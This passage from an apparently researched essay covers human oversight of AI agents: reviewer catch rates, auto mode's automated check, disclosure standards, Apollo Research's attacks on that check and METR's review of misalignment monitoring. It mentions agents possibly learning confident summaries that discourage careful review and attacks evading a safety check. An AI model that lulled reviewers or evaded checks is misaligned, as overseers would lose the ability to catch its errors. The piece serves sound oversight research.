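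Agents may also change before a trial ends. A live test under Article 60 can take six months, and the company may want to install a new model after two. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) argues that a changed agent shouldn't automatically keep its earlier authority. The paper also distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it applies to the present situation. An agent that passed its tests in a calm stock market might need human approval for every trade during a crash, even if the agent hasn't changed. Shajari tested software for restricting agents in this way, using prepared scenarios and a simulated broker. The tests show that the mechanism can work, but not that it would restrict a real agent at the right moments.

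In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans. The published test results cover only Claude Code. They may be valid for coding, but an agent that handles email or documents can do different kinds of damage, and the results don't show how well auto mode's check recognises them.

Repeating all five stages after every update would be impractical, so the organisation could list in advance which tests each kind of change requires. A new model might need another round of simulation and planted faults, while a new approval screen might need only the planted faults. With the 20 reviewers in the earlier example, testing with 29 faults would take about six working days, while 299 would take 60. The FDA has a comparable arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes and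 how it will test them, then make those changes without a new application.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can't judge a claim about human oversight from the catch rate alone. A report on an oversight design should disclose at least the following:

- Where the reviewer model came from. A rate measured on the organisation's own staff deserves more weight than one that the researcher assumed, and if a language model played the reviewer, the report should give its name, version and instructions.
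- The results under rival reviewer models, including any that reverse the ranking of designs.
- The workload, meaning how many requests each reviewer handled, over how long, how many were dangerous and what else the reviewer was doing at the time.
- Who the reviewers were, how the researchers recruited and trained them, and how much individuals differed.
- How often the people who labelled the cases disagreed, and whether the conclusion holds under each person's labels.
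- Who ran and paid for the study, whether they sell the product, and who chose the test cases.

The last item matters even when the researchers are careful, because a developer can improve a system against the same cases it will later report. Anthropic addressed this problem with Apollo Research, the safety company that attacked auto mode. Apollo shared some successful attacks, which Anthropic used to strengthen the check, and withheld others for a second test. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved check caught about half of those the original check had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

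Outside reviewers can also examine evidence that a company doesn't publish. In October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards. After seeing examples that the public version left out, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

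### Automate the checks or support the reviewer

If an organisation follows these stages and finds that its reviewers miss too much, it could automate more of the checking or try to make the reviewers better at it.

Anthropic argues for automation because approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that people do this badly. An automated check isn't affected by boredom, and it lets the agent work for longer without interruption. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, users completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), although keen users may have been more productive anyway.

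Mitchell and colleagues would rather redesign agents around the people who oversee them. They draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when intervention is needed. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads fluently, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage careful reading.

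Their remedies include having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and asking them at important moments what evidence would change their mind. Organisations could also rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the underlying work without AI, and prevent people who benefit from an action from approving it. Several of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and a few are new, so it isn't known how well they work with agents. Experiments on approval screens give mixed support. Hossain and colleagues found that people refused far more unsafe requests when they had better information, but the new interface that Grunde-McLaughlin's team built made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

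Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has demonstrated that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary, and that training on human feedback can't remove the need for oversight if the people giving the feedback have stopped paying attention. They also doubt that users will adapt as they did to search engines, because approving a series of actions while an agent is working is harder than judging a list of search results.

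The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues support automatic checks for things that don't require judgement, so that people can save their attention for decisions that do. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The evidence for automation is stronger for routine commands, even after discounting it because most of it comes from the company selling the product.

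High-stakes changes are the difficult case because a developer who has used auto mode for months will have had little practice reviewing commands. That developer may be less tired and take a rare request more seriously, or may have forgotten what to look for. A company could test this by randomly assigning developers to manual approval, auto mode, or auto mode with regular review exercises. After three months, it would plant the same dangerous production change in each group and compare how many people stopped it.
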